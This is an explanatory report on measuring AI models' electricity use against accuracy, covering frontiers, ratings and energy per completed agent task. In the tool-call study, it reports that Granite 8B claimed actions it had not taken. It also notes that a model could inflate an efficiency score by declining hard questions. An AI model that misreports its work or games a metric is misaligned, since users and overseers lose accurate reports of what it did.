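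### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* in 2022. They predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if everyone in the field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, chips made for AI, cloud data centres and sites with clean electricity.

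GLaM, a Google model from 2021, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 but took 2.8 times less energy to train. Because the electricity was also about five times cleaner, emissions were about 14 times lower. Patterson and colleagues also measured Google's electricity use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Machine learning accounted for 10% to 15% of the total each time, even though Google was using it more and more.

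The forecast has done badly so far. An early check, *Counting Carbon* (2023), was ambiguous. It covered 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in emissions within each type of task, and emissions from training translation models had peaked in 2019. But *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) reported that the impact of training was still growing and that efforts to cut carbon had failed to curb it. Patterson and colleagues could answer that the decade isn't over and that not everyone has adopted all four practices. But the impact has kept rising even as chips made for AI and mixture-of-experts designs like GLaM's have become common.

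The problem was already visible in their own evidence. A steady share of Google's electricity meant a growing amount, because the company's total use rose every year. Google could also have halved GLaM's training energy again by stopping once the model matched GPT-3, but it kept training to get a better model.

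## The case for keeping accuracy and electricity as two separate numbers

Some researchers would publish accuracy and electricity side by side and let readers weigh them, because a single ratio hides the developer's choice between higher accuracy and lower electricity use. Another developer could reasonably have stopped training GLaM earlier to save electricity, for example. Under such a ratio, a model that gets 20% of its answers right on 0.02 kWh and one that gets 80% right on 0.08 kWh both score 1,000 percentage points per kilowatt-hour.

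### A worked example with medical questions

*Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta on medical questions. The models have between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and all ran on the same Nvidia A40 chip. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. For most questions, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to each option instead of having the model write an answer, so the electricity figures are small and include no long reasoning.

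The table covers seven of the models as their developers released them. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Electricity for the test (kWh) | Points per kWh | Points above 25%, per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.7% | 0.012 | 3,390 | 1,310 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9% | 0.022 | 2,770 | 1,630 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.7% | 0.022 | 2,220 | 1,080 |
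| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 0.038 | 1,830 | 1,170 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6% | 0.040 | 1,710 | 1,090 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 24.9% | 0.015 | 1,660 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.7% | 0.077 | 970 | 650 |

Llama-3.2-1B has the highest accuracy per kWh, although it got 59% of the questions wrong. Gemma-3-270M did no better than guessing, yet its accuracy per kWh is 1.7 times that of Qwen3-14B, the most accurate model. It also ranks above three other models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

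A program that always picked the first option would have a far higher ratio still, because it would get about a quarter of the questions right on almost no electricity. Subtracting the 25 points that guessing earns, as in the last column, moves Gemma-3-270M to the bottom and Llama-3.2-3B to the top. But Qwen3-14B still ranks well below Qwen3-0.6B, which got fewer than half of the questions right.

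The gains from each step up in size are more informative. Going from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-4B adds 19.8 points for 0.018 kWh, or about 1,100 points per extra kWh. Going from 4B to 14B adds 6.2 points for 0.037 kWh, or about 170 points per extra kWh. Those six points might be worth the electricity to a hospital but not to a company sorting its mail. The scores have standard errors of about three points, so the second gain is uncertain, but it was similar (6.8 points) after Sudhi and colleagues trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on medical questions.

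### Correct answers or avoided errors

The result also depends on whether the ratio counts right answers or wrong ones. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B got 49.5% right using 0.031 kWh, and Qwen3-14B got 81.0% right using 0.089 kWh. Sudhi and colleagues describe this as 64% more accuracy for 187% more electricity and call the environmental cost disproportionate. But measured by errors, the improvement is almost in proportion to the electricity used, because the share of wrong answers fell 2.7-fold, from 50.5% to 19.0%, while electricity use rose 2.9-fold.

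Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which limits how well a larger model can do on accuracy per unit of electricity. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, its successor can at most double that accuracy. A successor that uses more than twice the electricity will therefore have a worse ratio, even if it answers every question correctly.

Some scores have no natural zero, so a ranking by score per joule can depend on where the scale starts. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) highlights two models that make pictures from text. They scored 1,056 and 1,123 on a scale like the one used for chess players, where only the differences between scores mean anything, and used 2,626 and 3,215 joules respectively. Dividing score by energy puts the first model ahead. If the scale started 1,000 points lower, the scores would be 56 and 123, and the second model would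 be ahead.

### The accuracy-energy frontier

The accuracy-energy frontier compares models without dividing accuracy by electricity. One way to find it is to sort the models from least to most electricity, keep the first, and then keep each later model only if it is more accurate than every model already kept. Each dropped model is no more accurate than some kept model and uses at least as much electricity.

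In the medical test, Llama-3.2-1B used less electricity than Gemma-3-270M and got more answers right, so we can rule out Gemma-3-270M without deciding how many points of accuracy a kilowatt-hour is worth. Sudhi and colleagues found that 9 of their 26 versions (13 original and 13 fine-tuned) were on the frontier. In the largest such measurement, Yang and Armour found that 21 of 82 were.

Sometimes the frontier shows that there is no trade-off. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) compared language models with much simpler programs on sorting texts into categories. The simpler programs always used less electricity, and one of them was also the most accurate, so every language model was off the frontier. Among the language models, Qwen 2.5 7B used a seventh of the energy of the 72B version and was seven percentage points less accurate. The study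 calls that loss minor, but users could disagree.

The frontier also shows where further gains in accuracy start to take much more energy. *HoliBench* (2026) measured 15 model setups on summarising text. Above about 80% accuracy, each extra point took more than ten times as much energy as it did at lower accuracy. Some setups used up to 12 times as much energy as others with similar accuracy.

Readers still have to choose among the models on a frontier, and very small differences can determine which models are on it. The original Qwen3-0.6B is on the frontier of the medical test because it used about 1% less electricity than Llama-3.2-3B, although it was 12 points less accurate. A second run could easily reverse a 1% difference.

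Sudhi and colleagues also object that the frontier gives no guidance about models that are not on it. Qwen3-4B just misses it, while Gemma-3-4B, with 55.2% accuracy on 0.046 kWh, is far away. But the distance is easy to measure. Qwen3-4B used 1.05 times as much electricity as the model that used the least electricity while being at least as accurate, and Gemma-3-4B used 2.1 times as much. Yang and Armour report the same comparison for the models in their study.

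### A minimum accuracy, then the least electricity

One way to choose a point on the frontier is to decide how accurate the model has to be, then use the version that meets that requirement with the least electricity. The choice among all 26 versions in the medical test changes with the requirement.

| Minimum accuracy | Model chosen | Accuracy | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Llama-3.2-3B, original | 60.9% | 0.022 |
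| 69% | Llama-3.1-8B, original | 69.6% | 0.038 |
| 70% | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 74.2% | 0.054 |
| 75% | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 0.064 |
| 80% | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 0.089 |

Each of these models is on the frontier. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 40 models on accuracy, speed and size, and likewise found that most of the models on its frontier were the smallest that reached a given level of accuracy.

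The weakness of the method is that somebody has to set the minimum accuracy, and a small change to it can matter a lot. Raising it from 69% to 70% increases the electricity used by 42%, because Llama-3.1-8B then falls short by 0.4 points, which is much less than the uncertainty in its score.

Chip makers already compare their products this way. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes an industry benchmark that compares how many questions each system processes per joule, and includes only systems that reach a set accuracy. For the language model BERT, the benchmark has two accuracy requirements, 99% and 99.9% of the model's accuracy at full numerical precision. Systems that met the stricter requirement were half as efficient on average.

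The efficiency gap between systems that meet the 99% requirement and those that meet the 99.9% requirement has narrowed. Companies at first had to use 16-bit numbers to reach 99.9%, and those systems were about 50% as efficient as the ones that met the 99% requirement. Newer chips can reach 99.9% with a type of 8-bit number, which raised their relative efficiency to about 85%. The electricity needed for the final gain in accuracy therefore depends on the hardware as well as the model. Tschand and colleagues recommend that the benchmark also report the additional energy used for each improvement in accuracy.

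Da Silva Barros and colleagues apply a looser version of the rule to AI as a whole. For each task, they looked for a small model that scored close to the best. In translation, for example, the best model scored 32.1 and used 442 joules, while a smaller one scored 32.0 and used 111. They estimate that choosing such models everywhere would have cut AI's energy use by 27.8% in 2025, and that always choosing the best model would have raised it by 111%. The estimated saving ranged from 1% to 98% across tasks, so a single exchange rate between accuracy and electricity would suit some tasks badly.

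### Ratings that combine the two numbers

Sudhi and colleagues argue that practitioners need a joint measure in addition to the two separate numbers, and they use one from *Smart but Costly?* (Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues, 2025). Mehditabar and colleagues reject a plain ratio because it assumes that accuracy should rise in proportion to electricity. They propose two ratings, each from 1 to 5, that platforms could attach to models as a tag.

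The simpler of the two is called CIRC, short for Concentric Incremental Rating Circles. It starts by rescaling accuracy so that the least accurate model in the set gets 0 and the most accurate gets 1. It does the same for electricity but reverses the scale, so that the model using the least gets 1. A perfect model would score 1 on both. The rating depends on how far a model is from that point:

distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − efficiency)²)

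The largest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41. CIRC divides it into five equal bands of about 0.28. A model in the nearest band gets a 5 and one in the farthest gets a 1.

In the medical test, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B was the most accurate version and used the most electricity, so it scored 1 for accuracy and 0 for efficiency. The original Gemma-3-270M scored 0 for accuracy and 0.96 for efficiency. Both have a distance of 1.00, which gives them a rating of 2. CIRC therefore gives the same rating to a model that got 81% right and one that was guessing. This will happen in any set where the most accurate model uses the most electricity and the least accurate uses about the least.

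This happens because rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1 makes the whole range of accuracy, 56 points here, count as much as the whole range of electricity, 0.077 kWh. A 20-watt laptop uses that much in about four hours. Sudhi and colleagues accept that medical users may want to give accuracy more weight, and report that doing so moves the larger models up but leaves the middle ratings largely stable.

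The other rating, OTER (Observation to Expectation Rating), compares each model's accuracy with the accuracy expected at its efficiency. To estimate expected accuracy, it removes outliers and fits a curve through the remaining models, with accuracy falling as efficiency rises. It then divides each model's actual accuracy by the value on the curve, so a result above 1 means the model is more accurate than expected. Finally, OTER splits the range between the lowest and highest results into five equal bands.

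Mehditabar and colleagues tried both ratings on 22 popular open models for programming, none with more than 9 billion parameters. The models wrote programs for 150 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the team ran the programs to see whether they worked. The models also wrote short descriptions of 500 pieces of Python code, which a formula scored by how closely the words matched a reference. The team ran every test three times on a single chip and measured the electricity used.

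Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct was the most accurate model on the programming problems and one of the more efficient, and it scored 5 on both the CIRC and OTER ratings. On the descriptions, it scored 3 on CIRC and 2 on OTER. Granite-8b-code-base was the most accurate model on the descriptions but among the least efficient, and it scored 2 on CIRC and 5 on OTER. A buyer who wanted one number would first have to choose between these two methods of calculating it.

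The team found no significant link between a model's size and its rating, but with only 22 models in three size groups, the test could have missed a moderate one.

### What happens when a new model joins the set

Both ratings are relative to the other models in the set, so adding a model can change the ratings of the existing ones. Mehditabar and colleagues checked this by leaving out one model at a time and recalculating the rest. For CIRC on the programming problems, ratings moved by an average of 0.024, which they took as a sign of stability. They also say that the ratings stay the same if a new model falls within the existing range of accuracy and efficiency, but need recalculating otherwise.

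Leaving out one model, Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, accounts for about 0.022 of the 0.024 average change in rating across the 22 trials. Seed-Coder is far more accurate than the rest, and the next-best model reaches only 0.58 on the rescaled accuracy scale. Recalculating CIRC from the published table without Seed-Coder raises the ratings of 10 of the other 21 models by one. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, for example, goes from 4 to 5. Leaving out most of the other models changes almost nothing, because they don't set the ends of the scale.

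New models are often better than existing ones, so a public ranking would regularly lower the ratings of older models whose accuracy and electricity use had not changed. A customer who bought a model rated 5 could find it rated 4 a month later.

Adding Seed-Coder changes the frontier too, but in a more useful way. It removes only deepseek-coder-7b-instruct, which is less accurate and less efficient than Seed-Coder. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 3B stay on because they use less electricity than Seed-Coder. The plain ratio of accuracy to electricity has an advantage over both ratings here, because it doesn't depend on the other models.

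### Which cost to count

Keeping accuracy and electricity separate doesn't settle which numbers to report. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues at Google (2021) showed that three common measures of a model's cost (its number of parameters, the number of calculations it performs and the time it takes) can rank the same models differently. This happened with two of their image-recognition models.

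| | 48 narrower layers | 12 wider layers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| Parameters | 93 million | 102 million |
| Calculations per image | 4.43 billion | 4.44 billion |
| Time per image | 0.64 ms | 0.35 ms |

The 48-layer model is more accurate than the 12-layer model and uses about the same number of parameters and calculations, so it is better by both measures. But a chip has to finish one layer before it starts the next, while it can do much of the work within a wide layer at once. The 12-layer model is therefore almost twice as fast and has 1.7 times as much accuracy per millisecond.

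Parameter counts can mislead even more. An image model cuts a picture into squares and treats each one much as a language model treats a token. When Dehghani and colleagues widened the squares from 8 pixels to 64, the parameter count rose from 87 million to 95 million, while the number of calculations fell by a factor of more than 80. They recommend plotting accuracy against every available measure of the resources a model uses, instead of highlighting just one.

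They didn't measure electricity, and measuring it would avoid part of the problem. Someone who cares about power bills or emissions wants to know electricity use, and parameters and calculations are only stand-ins for it. Their argument still applies to a user who also cares about speed or memory and may need more than two numbers.

A single efficiency figure can also hide the reason for a poor result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked models by accuracy and by how efficiently they used tokens, and the two rankings differed considerably (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order). Many of the less efficient models finished their answers but got them wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens before then. A higher output limit might help Gemini but would do little for the models that finished with wrong answers.

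### The case for a single number

The best reply from defenders of a combined score is that a developer choosing among the thousands of models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts them, can't study a graph for each one. Mehditabar and colleagues argue that a tag would let developers pick models that are both accurate and efficient, and would give companies a reason to compete on both. Without a tag, buyers may look only at accuracy.

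*Inherited Weights* (2026) defends the ratio for places where electricity is scarce. It argues that the important questions for services such as lending and health triage are how much each correct answer costs and whether the model can tell when it is wrong. It therefore reports accuracy per joule, using electricity measured at the wall socket. But even this defence relies on a second measure, a check on whether a model's confidence matches its results, because a model could otherwise raise its score by declining the hard questions.

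Buyers do need a single number in the end, but it doesn't have to be the same one for everybody. A buyer can work out a total cost by adding the price of the electricity to the cost of the wrong answers:

total cost = electricity × price per kWh + wrong answers × cost of each one

The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B used 0.058 kWh more than the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B over the whole medical test. At 10 cents per kWh, that is about 0.6 cents for more than a thousand additional correct answers. Leaving aside the fine-tuning and the price of the chips, the larger model is the better choice for anyone to whom a wrong answer costs more than a thousandth of a cent. Emissions hardly change the result, since the difference was 22 grams of carbon dioxide. Yet the smaller model has the higher accuracy per kWh, 1,600 to 910, and CIRC gives it a 3 and the larger model a 2.

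The sum could favour the smaller model if errors cost almost nothing or if the larger model writes long answers. Either way, the buyer needs both accuracy and electricity use to calculate it, and can't recover them from a ratio or a rating. A site like Hugging Face could also give buyers a simple ranking by letting them set a minimum accuracy and sort the remaining models by electricity use.

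## Counting electricity per completed task instead of per answer

In most tests of accuracy per unit of electricity, a model answers one question at a time, and a wrong answer affects only that question. An AI agent works through many steps. To move a customer's flight, for example, it may have to look up the ticket, check whether the fare allows a change, charge a fee and email the new itinerary, with the model deciding what to do at each step. One wrong step can ruin the whole task and waste the electricity used for all the others.

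Some researchers measure energy per completed task. They divide all the electricity an agent uses, including on failed attempts, by the number of tasks it finishes correctly. Switching to this measure can reverse the ranking of two models. If a task is long enough, a small model that uses a tenth as much electricity per step as a large one can use more per completed task.

### Charging failed attempts to the successes

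Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, describe a reasoning task that the model Mistral 7B completed on its third attempt. The three attempts took 21 model calls and 487 joules, an average of 23 joules per call. Counting only the successful attempt gives 159 joules, about a third of the total. When the team forced attempts to time out, each failure on a reasoning task added about as much energy as a complete attempt. Energy per call changed by less than 15%, so reporting only that figure would have hidden almost all of the waste.

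The share of attempts that succeed, s, determines how much each success has to carry. For every success there are (1 − s) ÷ s failures, so Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, write

energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − s) ÷ s

An agent that succeeds half the time pays for one failed attempt with each success. At a quarter it pays for three.

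An agent can also finish a task with a wrong answer, because it often can't detect the error. Panigrahy and colleagues ran four models on the same 30 conversations, each requiring several calls to software tools, and checked whether the tools ended up in the correct state.

| Model | Finished | Correct | Joules per conversation | Joules per correct conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96% | 86% | 983 | 1,145 |
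| Granite 8B | 100% | 0% | 1,860 | undefined |
| gpt-oss 20B | 96% | 78% | 2,223 | 2,834 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 76% | 3,458 | 4,546 |

Granite got no conversations right, yet it ranks second-best by energy per conversation or per finished conversation. In the six cases the team checked by hand, its output contained tool calls written as text or reports of actions it hadn't taken. Earlier versions of Granite 8B score about 7.5% on such conversations on the benchmark's public leaderboard. At that rate, each success would take about 25 kilojoules, more than 20 times as much as with Qwen3 30B.

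Small models can fail completely on harder work too. In *SWEnergy* (2025), a study of agents that repair software, one agent used about 210 kilojoules with each of two small models. With one of them it repaired nothing in any repetition, so that pairing's energy per completed task is undefined.

The same calculation can be done with money. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the price of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. Because this cost is infinite for problems a model never solves, the paper also estimates the cost of hiring a qualified person and uses whichever is lower for each problem. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, the average cost was $15.33 with a choice between Llama-3.1-8B and an expert, and $2.03 with a choice between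 OpenAI's o3-mini and an expert. Electricity has no comparable ceiling, because an expert's time is expensive but uses little power. Energy per completed task therefore leaves out the value of the expert's time that a capable model saves.

### Why long tasks favour reliable models

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, calculate how energy per completed task grows with the number of steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and uses energy r per step, and a task needs L correct steps in a row. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. It then takes 1 ÷ p^L attempts on average to get one success, and each attempt uses rL. So

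energy per completed task = rL ÷ p^L

A limit on the number of attempts doesn't change this, because it reduces completed tasks and electricity use by the same factor.

Now compare model a with a more reliable model b that uses more energy per step. They use the same energy per completed task when

r_a L ÷ p_a^L = r_b L ÷ p_b^L

L cancels outside the exponents, which leaves (p_b ÷ p_a)^L = r_b ÷ r_a. Taking logarithms gives the crossover length:

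L* = ln(r_b ÷ r_a) ÷ ln(p_b ÷ p_a)

The less reliable model uses less energy per completed task when the task has fewer than L* steps, and the more reliable model uses less when it has more. If model a gets each step right 95% of the time, model b gets it right 99% of the time, and b uses ten times as much energy per step, then L* = ln 10 ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) = 2.303 ÷ 0.0412, or about 56 steps. The table gives energy as a multiple of what model a uses for one step.

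| Steps | a: attempts that succeed | a: energy per completed task | b: attempts that succeed | b: energy per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.05 | 99% | 10.1 |
| 20 | 36% | 56 | 82% | 245 |
| 56 | 5.7% | 990 | 57% | 983 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 16,900 | 37% | 2,730 |

At 20 steps a's tenfold advantage has shrunk to about fourfold, and at 100 steps b uses less than a sixth of a's energy.

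The crossover depends more on reliability than on the energy gap. A hundredfold gap would only double it, to 112 steps, whereas raising model a's reliability from 95% to 96% would move it from 56 to 75. Small errors in measuring reliability can therefore change the crossover a lot, especially when the two models are nearly equally reliable.

Energy is also unlikely to be the first reason to change models. Just below 56 steps, model a still uses slightly less energy, but it needs about 18 attempts per success, and somebody has to wait for them and check the results. Siraj and Barbati use the same formula to calculate separate crossovers for time and money. If model a were twice as fast per step, it would stop saving time after about 17 steps. Between the first crossover and the last, neither model is better on every measure, so the owner must decide which resource matters most.

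### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that one failed step ruins the attempt. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. If both models in the example repaired half of their errors at no extra cost, their reliabilities would rise to 97.5% and 99.5%, and the crossover would move from 56 to about 113 steps. An early mistake that stays in the conversation can also cause later ones. Siraj and Barbati handle both cases by replacing p^L with the measured share of attempts that succeed at each length. There is still at most one crossover if the less reliable model's success rate falls faster with length than the other's. Energy per step can also grow, because longer conversations take more computation to process. The crossover doesn't move if this energy grows at the same rate for both models, and it comes sooner if the energy grows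 faster for the small model.

The formula also assumes that failures are noticed only at the end, so every failed attempt uses electricity for all L steps. If an attempt stopped at its first wrong step, failed attempts would use less electricity and the crossover in the example would come at about 81 steps.

In practice agents can only guess that they are failing. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict failure from signals such as how confident the model was in its words and whether it was repeating itself. In tests on question answering and software repair with a model small enough for a laptop, the program cut the energy wasted on failed runs by 15% to 20% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. The saving in energy per completed task is smaller. It would be about 5% to 8% if failed runs took half of all the energy and the program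 stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

The least realistic assumption is that a failed task can always be retried. Retrying doesn't undo a payment sent to the wrong account. If a task allows one attempt and has to succeed 90% of the time, a model that is 95% reliable on each step can handle at most 2 steps, and one that is 99% reliable can handle at most 10. For longer tasks, Siraj and Barbati recommend asking a person to confirm each irreversible step instead of looking for another model.

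The formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Suppose a model always completes half of its tasks and never completes the others. Its success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts two attempts per completed task. But an agent that tries each task up to ten times would make eleven attempts per completed task, because it makes one attempt at each task it can do and ten at each task it can't.

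An agent also doesn't have to restart a task from the beginning after a failure. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3 30B with temporary failures, such as a tool error, on 30 tasks it normally completed. They compared restarting the task, resuming from the failed step, and going back to the start of the interrupted turn, meaning the work on the user's latest message. The table shows the results for a tool error late in the task.

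| Recovery | Correct (of 30) | Joules per run | Joules per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 | 1,711 | 1,833 |
| Resume | 24 | 1,208 | 1,510 |
| Repeat the interrupted turn | 27 | 1,295 | 1,439 |

Resuming used the least energy per run, but repeating the turn succeeded more often and used the least energy per completed task. Across all types of failure, resuming used 24% less energy per completed task than restarting when the failure came late. When the failure came early, restarting used 22% less than resuming, because it had little work to repeat and completed 112 of 120 tasks, compared with 91 for resuming.

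The team derived a rule for this choice. Let S be the energy already spent, E the energy of a fresh run, q the success rate of restarting divided by that of resuming, and D the extra energy that resuming uses beyond the unfinished work. Restarting uses less energy per completed task when

S < (q − 1)E + qD

After early failures the agent had spent 160 to 270 joules, and the right-hand side was at least 400. After late failures it had spent 670 to 760 joules, and the right-hand side was at most 400. The ranking of recoveries differed for some other models, so the rule probably applies to other models better than the percentages do.

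### A test with 15 models

Siraj and Barbati tried their formula on 15 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They made up two tasks of adjustable length. In one, the agent had to keep the running total of an order as lines were added and removed. In the other, it had to make the correct tool call for each change a customer made to five orders. Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps per task on one graphics card, and the team recorded the card's electricity use at every step. A run counted as completing a task of a given length if every step up to that point was correct.

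The model that used the least energy per completed task changed with length, and much sooner on the harder task.

| Steps | Running total | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B |
| 25 | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
| 40 | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 8B |
| 120 | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.8 27B |

At 20 steps of the running total, Llama 3.2 3B used 0.39 kilojoules per completed task, about a tenth of the 4.2 that Qwen3.8 27B used. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kilojoules, almost four times as much as Qwen3 8B. The largest model never used the least energy on the running total, even at 150 steps, but it used the least on the tool calls from about 50 to 60 steps. On the tool calls, the smaller Ministral 3 3B was slightly more reliable than Qwen3 8B and used about a third less energy per step.

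For each pair of models, Siraj and Barbati compared the crossover the formula predicts with the one they observed. The prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval for 72 of the 88 observed crossovers. The median gap between prediction and observation was 9 steps for the running total and 4 for the tool calls. In half of the 16 misses, nearly all of one model's runs had failed before the predicted length, so too few remained to locate the crossover.

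This is weaker support than 72 out of 88 suggests, partly because some of the intervals are wide. For example, the formula put the crossover between Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3.8 27B at 55 steps, with an interval from 23 to 88. Siraj and Barbati also estimated each model's reliability from the same runs they used to check the predictions, and they plan a further test on separate tasks. And because they counted a single wrong step as failure, the test assumed that agents never recover from mistakes. A constant error rate per step describes these runs fairly well, but real agents that can repair their errors may behave differently.

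### Whether an agent is worth its extra electricity

An agent can use several times as much electricity as a single answer to the same question. Panigrahy and colleagues compared the two methods on one school mathematics problem that both solved. The single answer used 142 joules, while the agent used 853 joules to plan, solve the problem twice and write a final answer.

An agent's extra work lowers the energy used per completed task only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises energy use. An agent that uses ten times the energy of a single call therefore has to succeed more than ten times as often, which is possible only if the single call fails more than 90% of the time.

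The team applied this rule to 45 comparisons across 23 kinds of task. In 41, the single call succeeded fairly often, and the agent used between 1.8 and 51 times as much energy per completed task. In 40 of those, the agent would have used more energy per completed task even if it had solved everything. The other four comparisons used an exact calculation that the models rarely got right alone but that the agent could do with a calculator. With Mistral 7B, the single call succeeded 3 times out of 30, and the agent used 4% as much energy per completed task as the single call.

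The agents in this study never checked whether their answers were correct, so better designs might improve the results. The comparison also excludes work that a single call can't do, such as updating a database.

Adding more agents can also use more energy without improving accuracy. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) compared a single query with designs of one, two and four agents on five software tasks, such as writing code and finding security flaws. In the four-agent design for writing code, one agent analysed the requirements, one wrote the program and two reviewed it. Four-agent designs used 6.4 times as much energy as the single query on average. The single query had the highest average accuracy on every task except finding security flaws, where the four-agent design did best.

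Of the 66 set-ups on the frontier between accuracy, energy and time, 36 used a single query, 23 used one agent and one used four agents. The models had at most 20 billion parameters, and the tasks were short enough to attempt in a single query. The study therefore doesn't show how teams of agents compare on long projects, where splitting up the work may matter more.

### Cheaper tokens, costlier tasks

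The unit also matters when choosing how many bits to use for each model parameter, because an agent can perform worse with fewer bits. Abkin and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two models, Qwen3-30B and Devstral Small 2, on 29 tasks that ranged from database queries to repairs of a large program. They calculated energy per token, energy per completed task for the model calls alone, and energy per completed task for the whole run, including tools and waiting.

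The 4-bit versions used 6% to 16% less energy per token on average. On one database question, the 4-bit Qwen3 used 14% less energy per token but 29% more per completed task, although both versions always answered correctly. It needed 59% more tokens, mostly because it kept leaving out a closing bracket when it submitted its answer and had to try again. Multiplying the ratios for energy per token (0.86) and tokens (1.59) by 0.94, to account for the slightly smaller share of energy used outside the model calls, gives 1.29.

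It is less clear how common such reversals are. The team ran all 29 tasks under three combinations of model and limits on the agent's work. In each combination, whichever of the 4-bit and 8-bit versions used less energy per token used more per completed task on 8 to 10 tasks, but chance alone would produce about 5 to 9 such reversals. Only three tasks in each combination showed a difference too large to be noise. On those, the 4-bit version used a median of 66% more energy per completed task, and 3.5 times as much in the worst case. Averaged over all tasks, it used 17% more than the 8-bit version in one combination and 8% less in the other two.

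An operator can check an agent's ordinary logs to see whether extra tokens cancel a per-token saving. A version that uses 14% less electricity per token uses less on model calls only if it needs less than about 16% more tokens per completed task.

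## Why measurements of a model's electricity use disagree

Published figures for the same model's electricity use can differ more than tenfold, which affects both energy per answer and energy per completed task. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which work out at about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh for the same model. Differences in answer length may explain part of the gap, but results also depend on which equipment a team counts, how busy its chips are and how it measures their power. Taking a large model's electricity use from one study and a small model's from another could therefore produce almost any ranking by accuracy per joule.

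### Which equipment counts

The measurement boundary is the equipment whose electricity a study counts. Many studies of open models count only the AI chips, because these have built-in power sensors that software can read. This leaves out the electricity used by the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies, and by the data centre's cooling.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, simultaneously measured the power drawn by different parts of a server running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell AI chips. While the model worked as a coding agent, the server drew an average of 1,406 W: 785 W for the AI chips, 333 W for the processors, 14 W for the memory, and 274 W for fans, power conversion losses and smaller components. Across all the kinds of work tested, the AI chips drew 55% to 59% of the server's power, so a study that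 measured only those chips would have missed 41% to 45%.

The share depends on the server. This server had two processors, each rated at 330 W, for only two AI chips. In a server with more AI chips per processor, the rest of the machine would probably use a smaller part of the electricity. Luo and colleagues also had no meter at the wall socket to check the server's own sensors, but they cite an earlier study of data-centre servers that found a similar share, about 60%.

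Elsworth and colleagues, who all work at Google, measured servers in daily use and report that a typical text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The active AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, processors and memory 0.06 Wh, spare machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other data-centre overhead 0.02 Wh. The total is about 1.7 times what the active chips used. The chips' share (58%) matches the share in the Blackwell study, but only Google's total includes data-centre overhead. The AI chips used about 70% of the electricity in Google's active servers.

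One of Luo and colleagues' tests shows how the total grows as the measurement boundary widens. In thinking mode, Qwen3.8-27B generated an average of 10,506 tokens for each AIME mathematics problem. The first three rows of the table come from their measurements. The fourth adds spare machines in the proportion Google reports. The last two use alternative figures for the data centre's overhead, Google's average of 9% and the 45% that Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes for an average US data centre.

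| Equipment counted | Wh per problem |
|---|---|
| The two AI chips | 51 |
| Chips, processors and memory | 72 |
| Whole server | 87 |
| Server and its share of spare machines | 96 |
| All of these, with 9% data-centre overhead | 104 |
| All of these, with 45% data-centre overhead | 139 |

Two studies could report 51 Wh and 139 Wh for the same answer and both be right. The difference matters less when one team compares several models on the same server. If the chips always use 55% to 59% of the total electricity, measuring only the chips will rarely change which model uses less.

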